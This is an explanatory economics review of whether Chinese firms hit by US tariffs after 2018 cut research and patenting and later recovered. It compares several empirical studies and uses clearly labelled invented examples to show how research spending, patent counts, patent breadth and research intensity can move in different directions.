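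This curve plots innovation against competition, not against time or the severity of a trade dispute. If a more severe dispute always meant less competition, moving from mild to severe disputes would mean moving along the inverted U from right to left, and innovation would be highest at some moderate level of conflict. Hu and colleagues instead found a U-shape, with radical innovation lowest at moderate severity, except in industries with a few dominant firms. The inverted U can't explain their main result unless disputes affect competition in some more complicated way.

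A trade dispute can also move firms in either direction along the curve. American tariffs protect American producers from Chinese rivals. China's tariffs, and American limits on what China can buy, do the same for Chinese producers at home. But Chinese exporters that lose American customers may try to sell more in China, which increases competition there.

*Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World* (Akcigit, Ates and Impullitti, 2026) extends this kind of model to two countries. A 2017 draft by Akcigit and colleagues describes two situations in which firms put especially high effort into research. A firm that has narrowly lost its home market to imports does defensive research to win it back, and a firm that is nearly good enough to export does expansionary research. A foreign tariff raises the quality a firm needs to export. In this model, a Chinese firm just short of the new requirement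 has good reason to do more research, but one far short of it does not.

Protection at home weakens defensive research because firms face less competition from imports. In the draft's simulation, a 20% rise in American trade barriers made American consumers up to 0.2% better off over the first decade, provided other countries did not retaliate. The gain came from profits that would otherwise have gone to foreign firms. Over longer periods, the weaker innovation caused large losses.

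### Domestic substitutes and state support

If American goods become expensive or unavailable, Chinese buyers have to look for other suppliers. A Chinese firm that can make the product gains customers, and research that was not worth doing before may become profitable. This favourable market-size effect is the most plausible cause of a lasting rebound in innovation.

The evidence that shortages steer innovation comes largely from energy. Acemoglu and Linn cite Popp's 2002 finding that patents on energy-saving technology rise with energy prices. They also describe a study of air conditioners sold at Sears, the American department store. Between 1960 and 1980, the air conditioners became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Between 1980 and 1990, after energy prices had risen, they became much more efficient but their cost changed little. A Chinese manufacturer's need for a replacement chip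 resembles the need for air conditioners that are cheaper to run, but the chip may be much harder to develop.

Substituting Chinese goods for American ones takes time because a customer has to test the new part, redesign its own product around it and trust the supplier to deliver. The customer may also keep buying American goods for as long as it can. Substitution helps only firms whose products compete with American imports. A Chinese furniture exporter, for example, gets no new customers when Chinese electronics companies stop buying American components.

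State support can work much faster, because a government can pay for research or patent filings within a budget year, though its full effect may still take decades. Akcigit and colleagues simulated the American research tax credit of 1981, which helped raise the average subsidy from about 5% to about 19% of research costs, and found that the gains kept growing for 50 years. Uncertainty weakens firms' response to support. In *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen found that high uncertainty typically halved the first-year response of manufacturing investment to changes in demand, and they expect it to weaken the response to government stimulus in the same way. Subsidies may also go to firms that the tariffs didn't affect, in which case national innovation can rise even if none of the affected firms recover.

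### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A firm chooses its research spending $R$ to make the following as large as possible:

$$a\,m\sqrt{R} - R$$

Here $m$ is the size of its market and $a$ is a constant that measures how much research helps it earn. The square root means that research has diminishing returns: four times the spending yields only twice the useful inventions. The best choice is the point where one more unit of research earns exactly one more unit of profit:

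$$\frac{a\,m}{2\sqrt{R}} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = \left(\frac{a\,m}{2}\right)^2$$

Research spending is therefore proportional to the square of the market. With $a = 0.2$, a market of 100 gives research spending of 100.

Suppose the firm makes machinery and sells 40 in the United States and 60 in China. A tariff halves its American sales, so its market falls to 80 and its research to 64. Chinese buyers then switch from American machines to Chinese ones, and the firm's home sales rise from 60 to 90. Its market grows to 110 and its research to 121. Without the switch, research would stay at 64 for as long as the tariff lasted.

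Other firms in the same dispute would do quite differently:

| Firm | US sales | Home sales | Research before | Research after the tariff | Research after buyers switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery maker | 40 | 60 | 100 | 64 | 121 |
| Machinery maker that mostly exports | 80 | 20 | 100 | 36 | 49 |
| Furniture maker | 40 | 60 | 100 | 64 | 64 |
| Machinery maker that sells only at home | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 225 |

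The firm that mostly exports would need its home sales to triple to recover fully. The furniture maker doesn't recover at all, because its Chinese customers were not buying American furniture.

The last row creates a problem for researchers who use difference-in-differences. Comparing the first machinery maker with the one that sells only at home gives −36 after the tariff and −104 after buyers switch. By then the exposed firm has more than recovered, but it falls further behind in the comparison because the other firm gained from the dispute without losing anything.

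Firms in the example can also change their research instantly. If the first machinery maker instead kept all its researchers for a year after losing half its American sales, its research intensity would rise before its research fell.

### Who should recover, and when?

If these mechanisms are right, several things should be visible in the data:

- Research spending should fall before patents do. If buyers take about two years to switch suppliers, the new demand arrives in 2020 or 2021, and with the French lag of two to five years the extra patents appear between 2022 and 2026. A study that ends in 2021 would miss all of them. A patent recovery before then, such as the narrowing gap that Liu and Li found for export controls in 2020 and 2021, probably has a faster cause, such as filing subsidies or patents on work that firms had already done.
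- Firms that depended on American customers and had few at home should not recover while the tariffs last, unless they find buyers in other countries.
- A rebound above the old level should occur mainly in products that China used to buy from the United States, such as chips and specialised machinery. It should be stronger where American export controls cut off supply than where American tariffs only reduced Chinese sales.
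- Small firms and firms with little access to credit should cut research more, and their research should recover less than their sales do.
- Firms close to their rivals in technology should respond to stronger competition with more research, and firms far behind with less.
- Chinese suppliers that never exported to the United States may increase their research without any dip.

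## Did Chinese firms hit by the tariffs innovate less, and did they recover?

The most detailed evidence suggests that Chinese firms hit by the tariffs innovated less than other Chinese firms and had not recovered by 2021. It comes from Ma and colleagues, who matched the accounts, patents and customs records of 2,669 publicly listed companies. Companies that faced higher American tariffs filed fewer patents and probably spent less on research, and they were still falling further behind in patents in the last year of the data. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the exposed firms had begun to fall behind in 2017, before the first tariff, and the estimates vary considerably depending on which firms are compared.

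### The main estimates

Every company in the sample applied for at least one patent between 2000 and 2021, and about half of them exported. Ma and colleagues calculated each firm's tariff exposure from what it sold to the United States in 2014–2016. They compared firms in the same industry and controlled for size, profitability, retaliatory tariffs, export controls and sanctions.

An increase of 10 percentage points in American tariffs was associated with Chinese firms filing 10.88% fewer patent applications, spending 9.51% less on research and producing patents 2.58% less similar to recent American ones. The estimate for patent applications is the most certain, with a margin of error from about a 7% fall to a 15% fall. The margin for research spending runs from a 20% fall to a 1% rise, so that estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than economists usually require.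 China's own tariffs on the American goods these firms imported had no clear effect on any of the three measures.

Some of the imprecision may come from firms that report no research spending. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers took the logarithm of one plus the amount spent. If they measured the amount in yuan, this value rises by almost 14 when a firm goes from reporting nothing to 1 million yuan, but by only 0.7 when a firm doubles its spending from 100 million to 200 million. A few firms that start or stop reporting research can therefore affect the estimate more than many firms that change how much they spend.

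The estimates are relative, and the raw averages show how much that matters:

| Yearly average per firm | 2014–2017 | 2018–2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications, exporters | 23.3 | 31.7 | 36% |
| Patent applications, non-exporters | 13.7 | 23.6 | 72% |
| Research spending, exporters (million yuan) | 164 | 325 | 98% |
| Research spending, non-exporters (million yuan) | 128 | 264 | 106% |

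Exporters filed more patents after 2018 than before and roughly doubled their research spending. They declined only relative to other firms, which grew faster. In yuan, exporters increased their research spending by more than non-exporters did, an average of 161 million against 136 million. A few very large companies dominate these averages, and some of the exporters sold little or nothing to the United States. The regression avoids both problems by using logarithms, which limit the influence of the largest firms, and by measuring each firm's own exposure, but it still shows only how more exposed firms did relative to less exposed ones.

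### No recovery by 2021

Ma and colleagues also estimated the effect for each year separately, which is the most direct test of a rebound. They used a simpler measure of exposure here, comparing firms whose American tariff rose with firms whose tariff did not. Patent applications at the exposed firms began to fall behind in 2017, and the gap grew through 2021. Research spending began to fall behind in 2018 and had not recovered by 2021. Patent similarity to the United States dropped noticeably in 2019 and stayed lower.

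The exposed firms therefore kept falling behind rather than recovering. Missing data are unlikely to explain this, because the Chinese patent records run to 2023.

Research spending is a better measure of recovery than patents. If Chinese patents respond to lost demand as slowly as French ones, with a lag of two to five years, then applications from 2021 mostly reflect business conditions between 2016 and 2019 and would hardly show a recovery that began in 2020. Research spending, which firms report every year, should have shown such a recovery but did not.

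However, the patent gap could have grown even if the harm from the tariffs did not. Firms whose American tariff rose had all been selling to the United States, while many of the others sold only in China. The pandemic may have affected the two groups differently, and the firms selling only in China may have won customers from American suppliers. Ma and colleagues compared firms within the same industry in each year, but this doesn't solve the problem because an industry can include both kinds of firm.

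No published study appears to track the patents or research spending of firms hit by the tariffs beyond 2021, so a later recovery is possible but undocumented.

### Why were exposed firms already falling behind in 2017?

The first Section 301 tariff took effect in July 2018, so it cannot have directly caused a fall in patent applications in 2017. Ma and colleagues suggest that firms expected the tariffs. A plan to reduce the trade deficit within 100 days had collapsed in mid-2017, and the US Trade Representative opened the Section 301 investigation that August.

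The explanation matters because 2017 counts as one of the "before" years in the main comparison. If firms cut their filings because they expected tariffs, the "before" average is too low, and the true effect is larger than 10.88%. If exposed firms' filings were growing more slowly for other reasons, the estimate includes a gap that would have opened without tariffs, and the true effect is smaller.

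There is little evidence that firms anticipated the tariffs. The investigation began with just over four months of 2017 left, and the US government did not announce its plan for 25% tariffs until April 2018. Benguria and colleagues describe the dispute as a surprise, and one of their tests supports this. They counted how often each listed company's annual report mentioned trade policy near words such as "risk" or "uncertainty". Between 2016 and 2017, these mentions rose no faster at companies that would later face higher tariffs than at others. Managers holding back patents for fear of tariffs would probably have told their shareholders. The patents are also Chinese, so they protect products from copying in China, and a firm that expects to lose American customers still needs that protection.

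Ma and colleagues ran a placebo test to see whether firms that would later face higher American tariffs were already doing worse. They compared 2015–2017 with 2012–2014, found no statistically significant differences, and concluded that earlier trends do not explain their results.

But all three placebo estimates are negative and not small. The midpoints of the placebo periods are three years apart, while those of the main periods are four years apart, so the third column scales the placebo estimates up by a third. All figures are for 10 percentage points of tariff.

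| Measure | Placebo estimate | Same trend over four years | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | −2.7% | −3.6% | −10.9% |
| Research spending | −4.3% | −5.7% | −9.5% |
| Patent similarity | −1.9% | −2.6% | −2.6% |

If these earlier trends were real and had continued, they would account for a third of the patent result, more than half of the research result and all of the similarity result. Each placebo estimate is imprecise enough to be due to chance, so the test neither establishes an earlier trend nor rules one out. At the edge of the margin of error, the earlier trend would account for about four fifths of the fall in patents.

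The test did reveal a strong earlier trend among firms that imported goods China would later tax. Their patent applications had already fallen behind by about 11% for each 10 percentage points of later retaliatory tariff. Ma and colleagues do not discuss this trend. Their placebo table also has the same sample sizes and measures of fit as the main results, to the third decimal place. Such a match is practically impossible with different outcomes, so it is probably a copying error, and the size of the placebo sample is unclear.

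An earlier trend probably explains some of the patent gap. The best guess from these numbers is that most of the gap came from the tariffs, or from something else that affected exporters differently from other firms after 2017.

### How precise are the figures?

*The Impact of the Trade War* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reported quite different numbers from largely the same data. It found 7.07% fewer patent applications and 15.4% less research spending for 10 points of tariff. The table compares these figures with the 2025 version and with two of its checks on smaller groups of firms. "Weak" means significant only at the 10% level, and "unclear" means too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

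| Comparison | Firms in the patent estimate | Patent applications | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 version | 3,480 | −7.1% | −15.4% |
| 2025 version | 2,542 | −10.9% | −9.5% (weak) |
| 2025 version, manufacturers only | 1,857 | −9.3% | −5.6% (unclear) |
| 2025 version, exporters only | 1,270 | −5.3% (weak) | −10.0% |

The 2024 sample included companies that had never applied for a patent. These companies could not cut back on patents, so removing them may be why the patent estimate rose. The researchers also stopped adjusting for sales and state ownership and began adjusting for exposure to export controls. The research estimate already varied within the 2024 version, from 14% to 32%, depending on whether the researchers adjusted for differences between industries and between firms.

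A margin of error covers chance variation but not uncertainty about the researchers' choice of firms and controls. Between the two versions, the patent estimate rose by half and the research estimate fell by more than a third, so the second decimal place in "10.88%" is meaningless. A range of 5% to 11% fewer patent applications would be fairer. The direction is the same in both versions, and in both the loss grows over time. In 2024, Ma and colleagues tested this by lengthening the "after" period one year at a time, and the estimates grew with each added year.

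For patents, the comparison among exporters deserves the most weight because it excludes firms that never sold abroad. This removes many of the other differences between exporters and home-market firms, such as how the pandemic affected them. The comparison halves the patent estimate but barely changes the research estimate. The similarity estimate shrinks to 1.4% and becomes unclear.

Ma and colleagues also recalculated exposure as a share of each firm's total sales, to account for how much the firm depended on the American market. This should be the better measure. The estimates for patents and research spending were still negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

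Studies disagree about how the tariffs affected research spending. Li, Liu and Yuan (2025), in *The Effect of the U.S.–China Trade War on Chinese Corporate Innovation*, found that the tariffs were associated with a relative rise in research spending at listed manufacturers. Ma and colleagues' estimate for the same kind of firm has a margin of error that runs from a 15% fall to a 4% rise, so a small rise would be consistent with both studies.

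### What exposed firms worked on instead

Exposed firms also seem to have changed the direction of their research. For each 10 percentage points of tariff, their patents became 2.69% less similar to American patents from the same or the previous year, and 2.11% less similar to those from four or five years earlier. The fall was 3.57% when Ma and colleagues compared the Chinese patents only with those of the 20 American companies that file most in each field. They reason that a firm gains less from matching the latest American products once tariffs make it hard to compete with them in the United States. But the differences between these three figures are smaller than their margins of error.

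Ma and colleagues tested whether firms had simply reworded their abstracts to avoid attention in Washington. They excluded patents also filed through the international patent system, which firms are most likely to write with foreign readers in mind, and the results hardly changed.

The study's main example is the drone maker DJI. According to the study, tariffs on Chinese drones rose from 25% in 2018 to about 170% in total by 2025. DJI had been developing high-resolution cameras and long-range video links, which suited professional film-makers and the wide open spaces of the United States. It shifted its focus to fast response and a stable signal. In the first year after the tariff increase, it doubled its sales of crop-spraying drones within China, and by the end of 2024 more than 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide. DJI is privately owned, so it is not among the listed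 companies in the sample, and its case cannot show how typical this change was.

DJI turned partly to European customers, but the average firm does not seem to have redirected its research toward Europe. For each 10 percentage points of American tariff, similarity to European patents fell by 2.69%, about as much as similarity to American ones, and similarity to Japanese patents fell by 2.46%. When Ma and colleagues controlled for the fall in similarity to American patents, the separate falls for Europe and Japan disappeared, which suggests a single movement away from what the advanced economies patent. An earlier trend could explain all of this movement, so the change of direction is less certain than the fall in patent numbers.

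### How much of the fall comes from lost sales?

The estimated loss of patents is surprisingly large for the amount of business at stake. Benguria and colleagues calculated that the average listed manufacturer made about 1.7% of its sales in the United States in 2016. Using the export response that Stanford SCCEI reports, a 10-point tariff would cut a firm's American sales by roughly 42%, and its total sales by $0.42 \times 1.7\% \approx 0.7\%$. If innovation shrinks in proportion to the market, patents should also fall by about 0.7%, far less than the estimated 10.88%. The 1.7% average includes manufacturers that do not export. The exporters in the Stanford summary depended much more on American customers, but even they would have lost only about 6% of their total sales.

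Ma and colleagues come to a similar figure with a full economic model. In the model, each product has many features, such as a drone's range or the stability of its signal, and customers in each country value them differently. A firm decides how much to innovate and how to divide the effort between features. For two features A and B, it divides its effort like this:

$$\frac{s_A}{s_B} = \left(\frac{v_A}{v_B}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\phi}}$$

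Here $s$ is the share of effort that goes to a feature, $v$ is what the firm would gain by improving it, and $\phi$ measures how quickly the returns to innovation diminish. Ma and colleagues set $\phi$ at 0.5, so the exponent is 2. Suppose American demand makes improving range twice as valuable to a drone maker as improving signal stability. The firm then puts four times as much effort into range as into stability, or 80% of the total. If a tariff shrinks its American sales until improving range is only 1.5 times as valuable, the firm puts 2.25 times as much effort into range, or 69% of the total.

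A tariff also lowers total innovation because each improvement earns less. The harm builds up over time, since in the model a firm's technology loses 8% of its value a year and new inventions have to replace what is lost.

In Ma and colleagues' model of 2,057 firms, the tariffs made exports to the United States 68% lower by 2021 than they would have been without them. Firms also innovated less and changed the direction of their innovation, which made those exports 3.3% lower than if they had kept innovating as before. The change of direction accounted for about a seventh of that 3.3%. The 68% estimate is probably too high. China's actual share of American imports fell from 22% in 2016 to 13% in 2024, and some firms obtained exemptions, evaded the tariffs or sent goods through other countries.

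In the model, 10 more points of tariff lower patent applications by 0.7%, only 6.5% of the estimated fall. The model explains more of the change in direction, accounting for 21% of the estimated fall in similarity. Ma and colleagues conclude that tariffs must also work in other ways. For example, Chinese firms may learn less from foreign research, or keep their innovation modest to avoid attention from American officials. A simpler explanation is that the estimate is too high because it also reflects an earlier trend and other differences between exporters and firms that sell at home. Both explanations may be true, and the existing data cannot separate them.

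The 3.3% loss of exports is also uncertain because it is based on the small fall in innovation in the model, not the much larger fall in the patent data. The loss would be greater if research became more expensive after 2018, perhaps because firms could learn less from the United States. Innovation would account for a 7.8% loss of exports if research costs rose by 10%, and an 18.5% loss if they rose by 50%.

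### Firms that gained from China's tariffs

Chinese tariffs on American goods seem to have encouraged some firms to innovate, probably because Chinese buyers switched to domestic substitutes. Ma and colleagues identified the technologies in which each firm had patented before 2018 and measured how heavily China later taxed American products that use them. For each 10 extra points of this protection, a firm filed about 17% more patent applications, with a margin of error from 4% to 30%.

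This result is the study's clearest sign of the force that could produce a rebound. But it concerns firms whose rivals faced tariffs, which may not be the firms that lost American customers. The estimate also covers 2018–2021 as a whole, so it does not show whether the extra patents came late, as they would in a rebound.

The measure of protection is also rough. Because tariffs are set by product and patents are classified by technology, the researchers linked the two through firms that had both exports and patents. If a toy exporter holds half its patents in chemistry, half of its toy exports count toward the tariff on chemistry.

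When Ma and colleagues controlled for this protection, exposure to the American tariffs had about the same effect. The growing success of protected firms therefore does not seem to explain why exposed firms fell behind, at least over the whole period.

They also compared firms by productivity. For each 10 percentage points of American tariff, patent applications fell by 12.4% at firms with below-median productivity and by 10.1% at the others. The difference is smaller than its standard error, so there is no good evidence that applications fell more at less productive firms. This weakens the contrast with French exporters, among whom the more productive firms accounted for the whole response.

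### Uncertainty and research spending

Benguria and colleagues examined uncertainty, using the annual-report measure described above. Their main comparison runs only from the end of 2017 to the end of 2018, though they followed investment and profits until the autumn of 2019. Their study can therefore show an early dip but not a recovery.

China's retaliatory tariffs raised firms' uncertainty more than American tariffs did. An extra 10 percentage points of retaliatory tariff raised a firm's uncertainty by 0.16 of a standard deviation. The estimate for the same increase in American tariffs was about 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero after the researchers allowed for differences between industries, regions and firms. This may be because firms find it harder to replace a supplier than a customer.

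A one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty was associated with 1.4% less capital investment in 2018, in addition to the 2.7% cut in research spending mentioned above. The investment loss grew to 2.0% by the third quarter of 2019. Profits did not fall at first but were 8.9% lower by the second quarter of 2019. In the version of the study published in 2022, Benguria and colleagues report reductions of 2.3% in both investment and research spending, and 11.5% in profits.

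Cuts to research spending may have led firms to report more uncertainty, rather than the reverse. A company writes its 2018 annual report in early 2019, when it already knows how much it spent on research. A manager who had cut the budget for another reason might blame the trade dispute, and the measure would record this as uncertainty.

Even if the whole effect is real, it is too small to explain Ma and colleagues' estimate of 9.51% for research spending. Ten points of retaliatory tariff would lower research spending by about $0.16 \times 2.7\% \approx 0.4\%$, and ten points of American tariff by less than 0.1%. Benguria and colleagues also found no clear direct effect of the tariffs on investment or profits, which they attribute partly to the small share of sales that went to the United States.

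Uncertainty may have done more harm than these figures suggest, because it spread beyond the firms that faced tariffs. Mentions of trade policy uncertainty across all listed companies more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2018. If this uncertainty made every firm more cautious about research, comparing exposed firms with unexposed ones would not capture that shared effect.

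## Why do other studies find that exposed Chinese firms spent more on research?

Li and colleagues contradict Ma and colleagues most directly, because they also measured research spending at listed companies but found that it rose with American tariffs. The two studies may disagree partly because they compare firms differently. Exposed firms can do worse than rivals in their own industry while the whole industry does better than others. Most of the other positive findings use different measures, such as patents granted, the number of technical fields a patent covers, or research as a share of sales, all of which can rise while research spending falls.

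### Competition from diverted exports

Li and colleagues compared listed manufacturers that faced larger American tariff increases with those that faced smaller ones. They attribute the rise in research to an escape-competition effect, which Yu and Wang (2026) summarise in *Does Sino–U.S. Trade Friction Promote Corporate Innovation Quality?* In this explanation, exporters that lost American orders sold more in China or in third countries, which made Chinese industries more competitive, and firms did more research to get ahead of their rivals. Li and colleagues found the rise strongest in industries whose firms were evenly matched before the tariffs, as the theory predicts. A general boom in research would not obviously favour those industries.

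The doubtful step in this explanation is that firms redirected their exports to the Chinese market. The exporters that Jiao, Liu, Tian and Wang followed hardly increased their sales in China, often because they had no sales network there. Listed companies are larger and more likely to have one, so this redirection may matter more among them.

Li and colleagues measured competition by analysing the text of companies' annual reports. Researchers who do this usually count words such as "competition" and "rival" and divide by the length of the report, so a 20,000-word report with 40 such words scores 2 per thousand. This can pick up pressure that profit margins miss, such as a new rival that has not yet taken any sales. But a manager who has already raised the research budget may mention rivals in the report to justify it, which would also raise the score.

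Benguria and colleagues also searched the annual reports of listed Chinese companies, but they looked for signs of uncertainty about trade policy. They found that research spending fell as uncertainty rose. Both results could be right, because the same tariff can make a firm more worried about its rivals and less sure about its future, and the effect on research depends on which response is stronger.

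### Comparisons within and between industries

Ma and colleagues compare each firm with others in its own narrowly defined industry. They point out that this removes any change in competition that affects the whole industry. But if diverted exports make an industry more competitive, firms that sell only at home will do more research too, and the comparison subtracts that increase from the measured effect. In the invented example below, every firm starts with research spending of 100.

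| Firm | Effect of lost American customers | Effect of stronger competition | Research afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter in a taxed industry | −10 | +15 | 105 |
| Home-market firm in a taxed industry | 0 | +15 | 115 |
| Exporter in an untaxed industry | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Home-market firm in an untaxed industry | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A researcher who compares the two industries finds that the tariff raised research by 10. A researcher who instead compares the exporter with the home-market firm in the taxed industry finds that the tariff lowered research by 10. Both calculations are correct, but the second measures only the harm from losing American customers.

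Some evidence suggests that this does not explain Ma and colleagues' results. They estimated that patent applications fell by 9.7% for 10 percentage points of tariff when they compared firms within industries, and by 9.0% when they did not. In their 2024 version, research spending also fell whether or not they adjusted for industry. But the test is incomplete because they still counted home-market firms in taxed industries as unexposed. A full test would assign every firm its industry's tariff.

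Comparing industries can overstate the effect of the tariffs. The US government aimed many of its tariffs at industries that Beijing was promoting under Made in China 2025. If subsidies were already raising research spending in those industries, the comparison would include some of that growth in the tariffs' estimated effect.

Yu and Wang describe how three other studies of innovation measured exposure. Chen, Zhang and Miao (2023) and Kong and colleagues (2024) used each firm's own dependence on exports, and both found less innovation. Tian, Zhang and Ge (2025) compared industries and found more. Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, and research on American firms facing new Chinese competitors found the opposite difference. *Escaping Product Market Rivalry Through Innovation* reports that the firms directly affected innovated more than others, and that industry-level measures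 did not show this.

### A rush of orders before the tariffs

American importers had good reason to stock up before tariffs rose. In December 2018, for example, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to postpone a tariff increase from 10% to 25% on $200 billion of Chinese goods, which gave importers several more months at the lower rate. *Does the Sino–US Trade Friction Promote Firm Innovation?* (Xu, Zhong and Zhang, 2022) argues that such a rush made Chinese exporters more innovative, because larger orders lowered unit costs and made better technology more worthwhile, and unmet demand allowed new firms to start exporting.

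Xu and colleagues used a government survey of technology firms from 2016 to 2019, with about 157,000 yearly records. The firms are mostly very small, typically with about 14 employees. The study counted all the intellectual property rights each firm received in a year and compared exporters with firms that did not export. From 2018, exporters received about 9% more than they would have if they had followed the other firms' trend. The two groups' trends did not clearly differ between 2016 and 2017.

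The gains were clearest in advanced manufacturing, where average exports doubled in 2018 and by 2019 were three times their 2017 level. In electronics and information technology, average exports fell by two thirds in 2018, and the number of rights exporters received did not rise relative to other firms.

This rise came too soon for the tariffs to have caused new inventions, although it looks like the opposite of an early dip. Many of the rights that firms received in 2018 came from applications and research that predated the first Section 301 tariff. Xu and colleagues found a similar rise in applications, which firms can file more quickly, but even those would have drawn mostly on earlier work.

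Their definition of an exporter could also produce the result by itself. A firm counts as an exporter in all four years if it exported in any of them. A young company that developed a good product in 2018 and first sold it abroad in 2019 is therefore in the affected group, even though it had lost no customers to the tariffs. When Xu and colleagues excluded firms that started or stopped exporting after the dispute began, the estimate fell by half, to about 4%, and was only weakly significant.

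Research can also help a firm export. *Export profitability and firm R&D* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that, among listed manufacturers, exporters that did more research lost less profit in the trade war. These firms were better at winning customers in Europe and Southeast Asia. If the same is true of small technology firms, innovative ones were more likely to become or remain exporters.

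The export figures do not look much like a rush to stock up either. Customers who stock up early buy less later, yet advanced manufacturers' exports rose by another half in 2019. The figures also cover sales to every country, not only the United States. The growth of young firms explains the pattern at least as well as stockpiling by worried American importers. Because Xu and colleagues adjusted for research spending, their estimate cannot show whether exporters spent more on research.

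### Broader patents and the adoption of AI

Yu and Wang studied the quality of patents at 2,074 listed manufacturers from 2014 to 2022. Their main measure is breadth, which is higher when a patent covers more technical fields:

$$\text{breadth} = 1 - \sum_k s_k^2$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of the patent's classification codes that fall in field $k$. A patent with all its codes in one field scores 0. A patent with its codes split evenly between two fields scores $1 - (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.5$, and one with its codes split evenly among four scores 0.75. Each firm's score for a year is the median score of its patents that year. The average score is 0.245, and at least half of the yearly scores are 0.

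They calculated exposure by multiplying the tariff increase in a firm's industry by the share of its 2017 sales that came from exports. The average tariff increase was 16.67 percentage points, so a typical manufacturer that exported a fifth of its output has an exposure of $0.1667 \times 0.2 \approx 0.033$. By their estimate of 0.288, the tariffs raised this firm's breadth by about $0.288 \times 0.033 \approx 0.01$, or 4% of the average. The export share includes sales to all countries, so a firm that exports only to Europe can count as highly exposed to American tariffs.

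The yearly estimates rise gradually without dipping. They are positive but not statistically significant for the first two years, then significant for the next two, which correspond to patents from about 2021 and 2022. This delay fits the time that research takes.

The result also fits an earlier trend. The estimates were drifting upward before the tariffs, and a straight line through them would reach 0.16 by the last year, more than a third of the 0.43 that Yu and Wang found. The early estimates are imprecise, so this drift may be chance. Yu and Wang tested whether the early estimates were all zero and report a test statistic of 0.01, but given the individual estimates, the statistic for such a test could not be below 0.11. They may instead have tested whether the estimates *average* zero, which can happen when positive and negative estimates cancel out.

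These studies do not account for industries that were improving at different speeds. They controlled for Made in China 2025 by identifying firms in the programme's pilot cities, but much of its support went to particular industries. If those industries were already producing broader patents, the estimates would be too high.

Breadth is also a questionable measure of quality, since an important advance in chip-making may fall within a single field. Yu and Wang found improvements on two other measures, citations from later patents and the share of applications that were for invention patents. The citation result is more convincing, because the share can rise just because a firm files fewer minor patents.

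Yu and Wang argue that part of the improvement came from AI. They measured a firm's adoption of AI by counting uses of 73 keywords in the section of its annual report where managers discuss the business. The keywords include "machine learning" and "neural network", but also "cloud computing", "Internet of Things", "smart home" and "wearable devices". The count measures how much managers write about digital technology, and Yu and Wang acknowledge that this may not reflect how deeply or effectively a firm uses AI.

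Their argument has two steps. More exposed firms used more of these keywords, and firms that used more of them had broader patents the following year. Multiplying the two effects gives the part of the improvement that ran through AI:

$$\frac{\text{effect through AI}}{\text{total effect}} = \frac{0.009}{0.288} \approx 3\%$$

Even if both steps are causal, AI would account for about 3% of the improvement, which is an increase in breadth of about 0.0003 for the manufacturer that exports a fifth of its output.

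The second step is probably not purely causal. A firm that hires a technically minded chief executive, or wins a government grant to modernise, may both write more about AI and do research in more fields. Yu and Wang's statistical tests show that the product of the two effects is unlikely to be zero, but they cannot rule out such a common cause. Yu and Wang also measured exposure and keywords in the same year, so the dates do not show that the tariffs came before the AI.

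AI can also raise a patent's breadth without making the patent better. For example, a washing machine patent may have all its codes in laundry equipment. If the manufacturer adds a neural network to control the cycle, the patent may gain codes in computing, and its breadth could rise from 0 to 0.5 even if the machine washes no better.

As further support, Yu and Wang report that the tariffs improved patent quality more at firms with more executives experienced in information technology. The estimates are 0.34 for these firms and 0.23 for the others. The gap is only about half its standard error if the two groups are independent, so it could easily be due to chance, although Yu and Wang found it highly significant in their own test.

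### Suppliers with a large customer in a risky country

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing weal and woe*, studied political risk in the countries where Chinese firms' largest customers are based. This risk is broader than trade policy and includes wars and political instability as well as embargoes. They found that a supplier invested more in research when its main customer's country became riskier. Their two reasons are that research keeps open the chance to expand later and that firms with enough cash can afford it.

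Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, where some of the researchers work, gives more detail in *Geopolitical tensions push Chinese manufacturers to innovate, new research finds* (2026). The study followed 958 listed firms from 2011 to 2022. Their largest customers were mostly in the United States, Hong Kong and Germany. The effect appeared only when the customer provided roughly 20% or more of the supplier's revenue. It was stronger in high-tech industries and at firms without political connections, which have less access to government help and bank loans.

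The outcome, however, was research intensity, which rises when sales fall even if research spending stays the same. Suppose a supplier has sales of 100 and spends 5 on research, and its largest customer cuts its orders by a third. If that customer provided 30% of sales, total sales fall to 90 and research intensity rises from 5% to 5.6%. If it provided only 5%, intensity rises to just 5.1%. Intensity therefore rises noticeably only when the customer is large, as Huang and colleagues found.

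The result for cash also fits this explanation, because a firm with savings can keep paying its researchers when orders fall. If some firms protected their research from a loss of sales, that would still be good for innovation, but it is different from increasing research in response to risk. An estimate of research spending in yuan would show whether firms maintained their spending or increased it.

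### Can the positive and negative results both be right?

| Study | Firms and years | Exposure | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Listed firms, 2014–2021 | Tariffs on the firm's own US exports | Firms in the same industry | Research spending and patent applications | Lower |
| Benguria and colleagues | Listed firms, 2017–2018 | Uncertainty in the firm's annual report | Firms whose uncertainty rose less | Research spending | Lower |
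| Li and colleagues | Listed manufacturers | US tariff increases | Less exposed manufacturers | Research spending | Higher |
| Yu and Wang | Listed manufacturers, 2014–2022 | Industry tariff times the firm's export share | Less exposed manufacturers in any industry | Patent breadth | Higher |
| Xu and colleagues | Small technology firms, 2016–2019 | Any exports in 2016–2019 | Non-exporters | Intellectual property rights granted | Higher |
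| Huang and colleagues | Listed firms, 2011–2022 | Risk in the largest customer's country | Firms with customers in safer countries | Research intensity | Higher |

One firm could fit several of these results at once. Suppose a firm's sales fall from 200 to 150, and it cuts research spending from 10 to 9. Its research intensity rises from 5% to 6%. It files 9 patents instead of 10, but each covers two fields instead of one. Its spending and patent count fall, as Ma and colleagues found, while its research intensity and the breadth of its patents rise.

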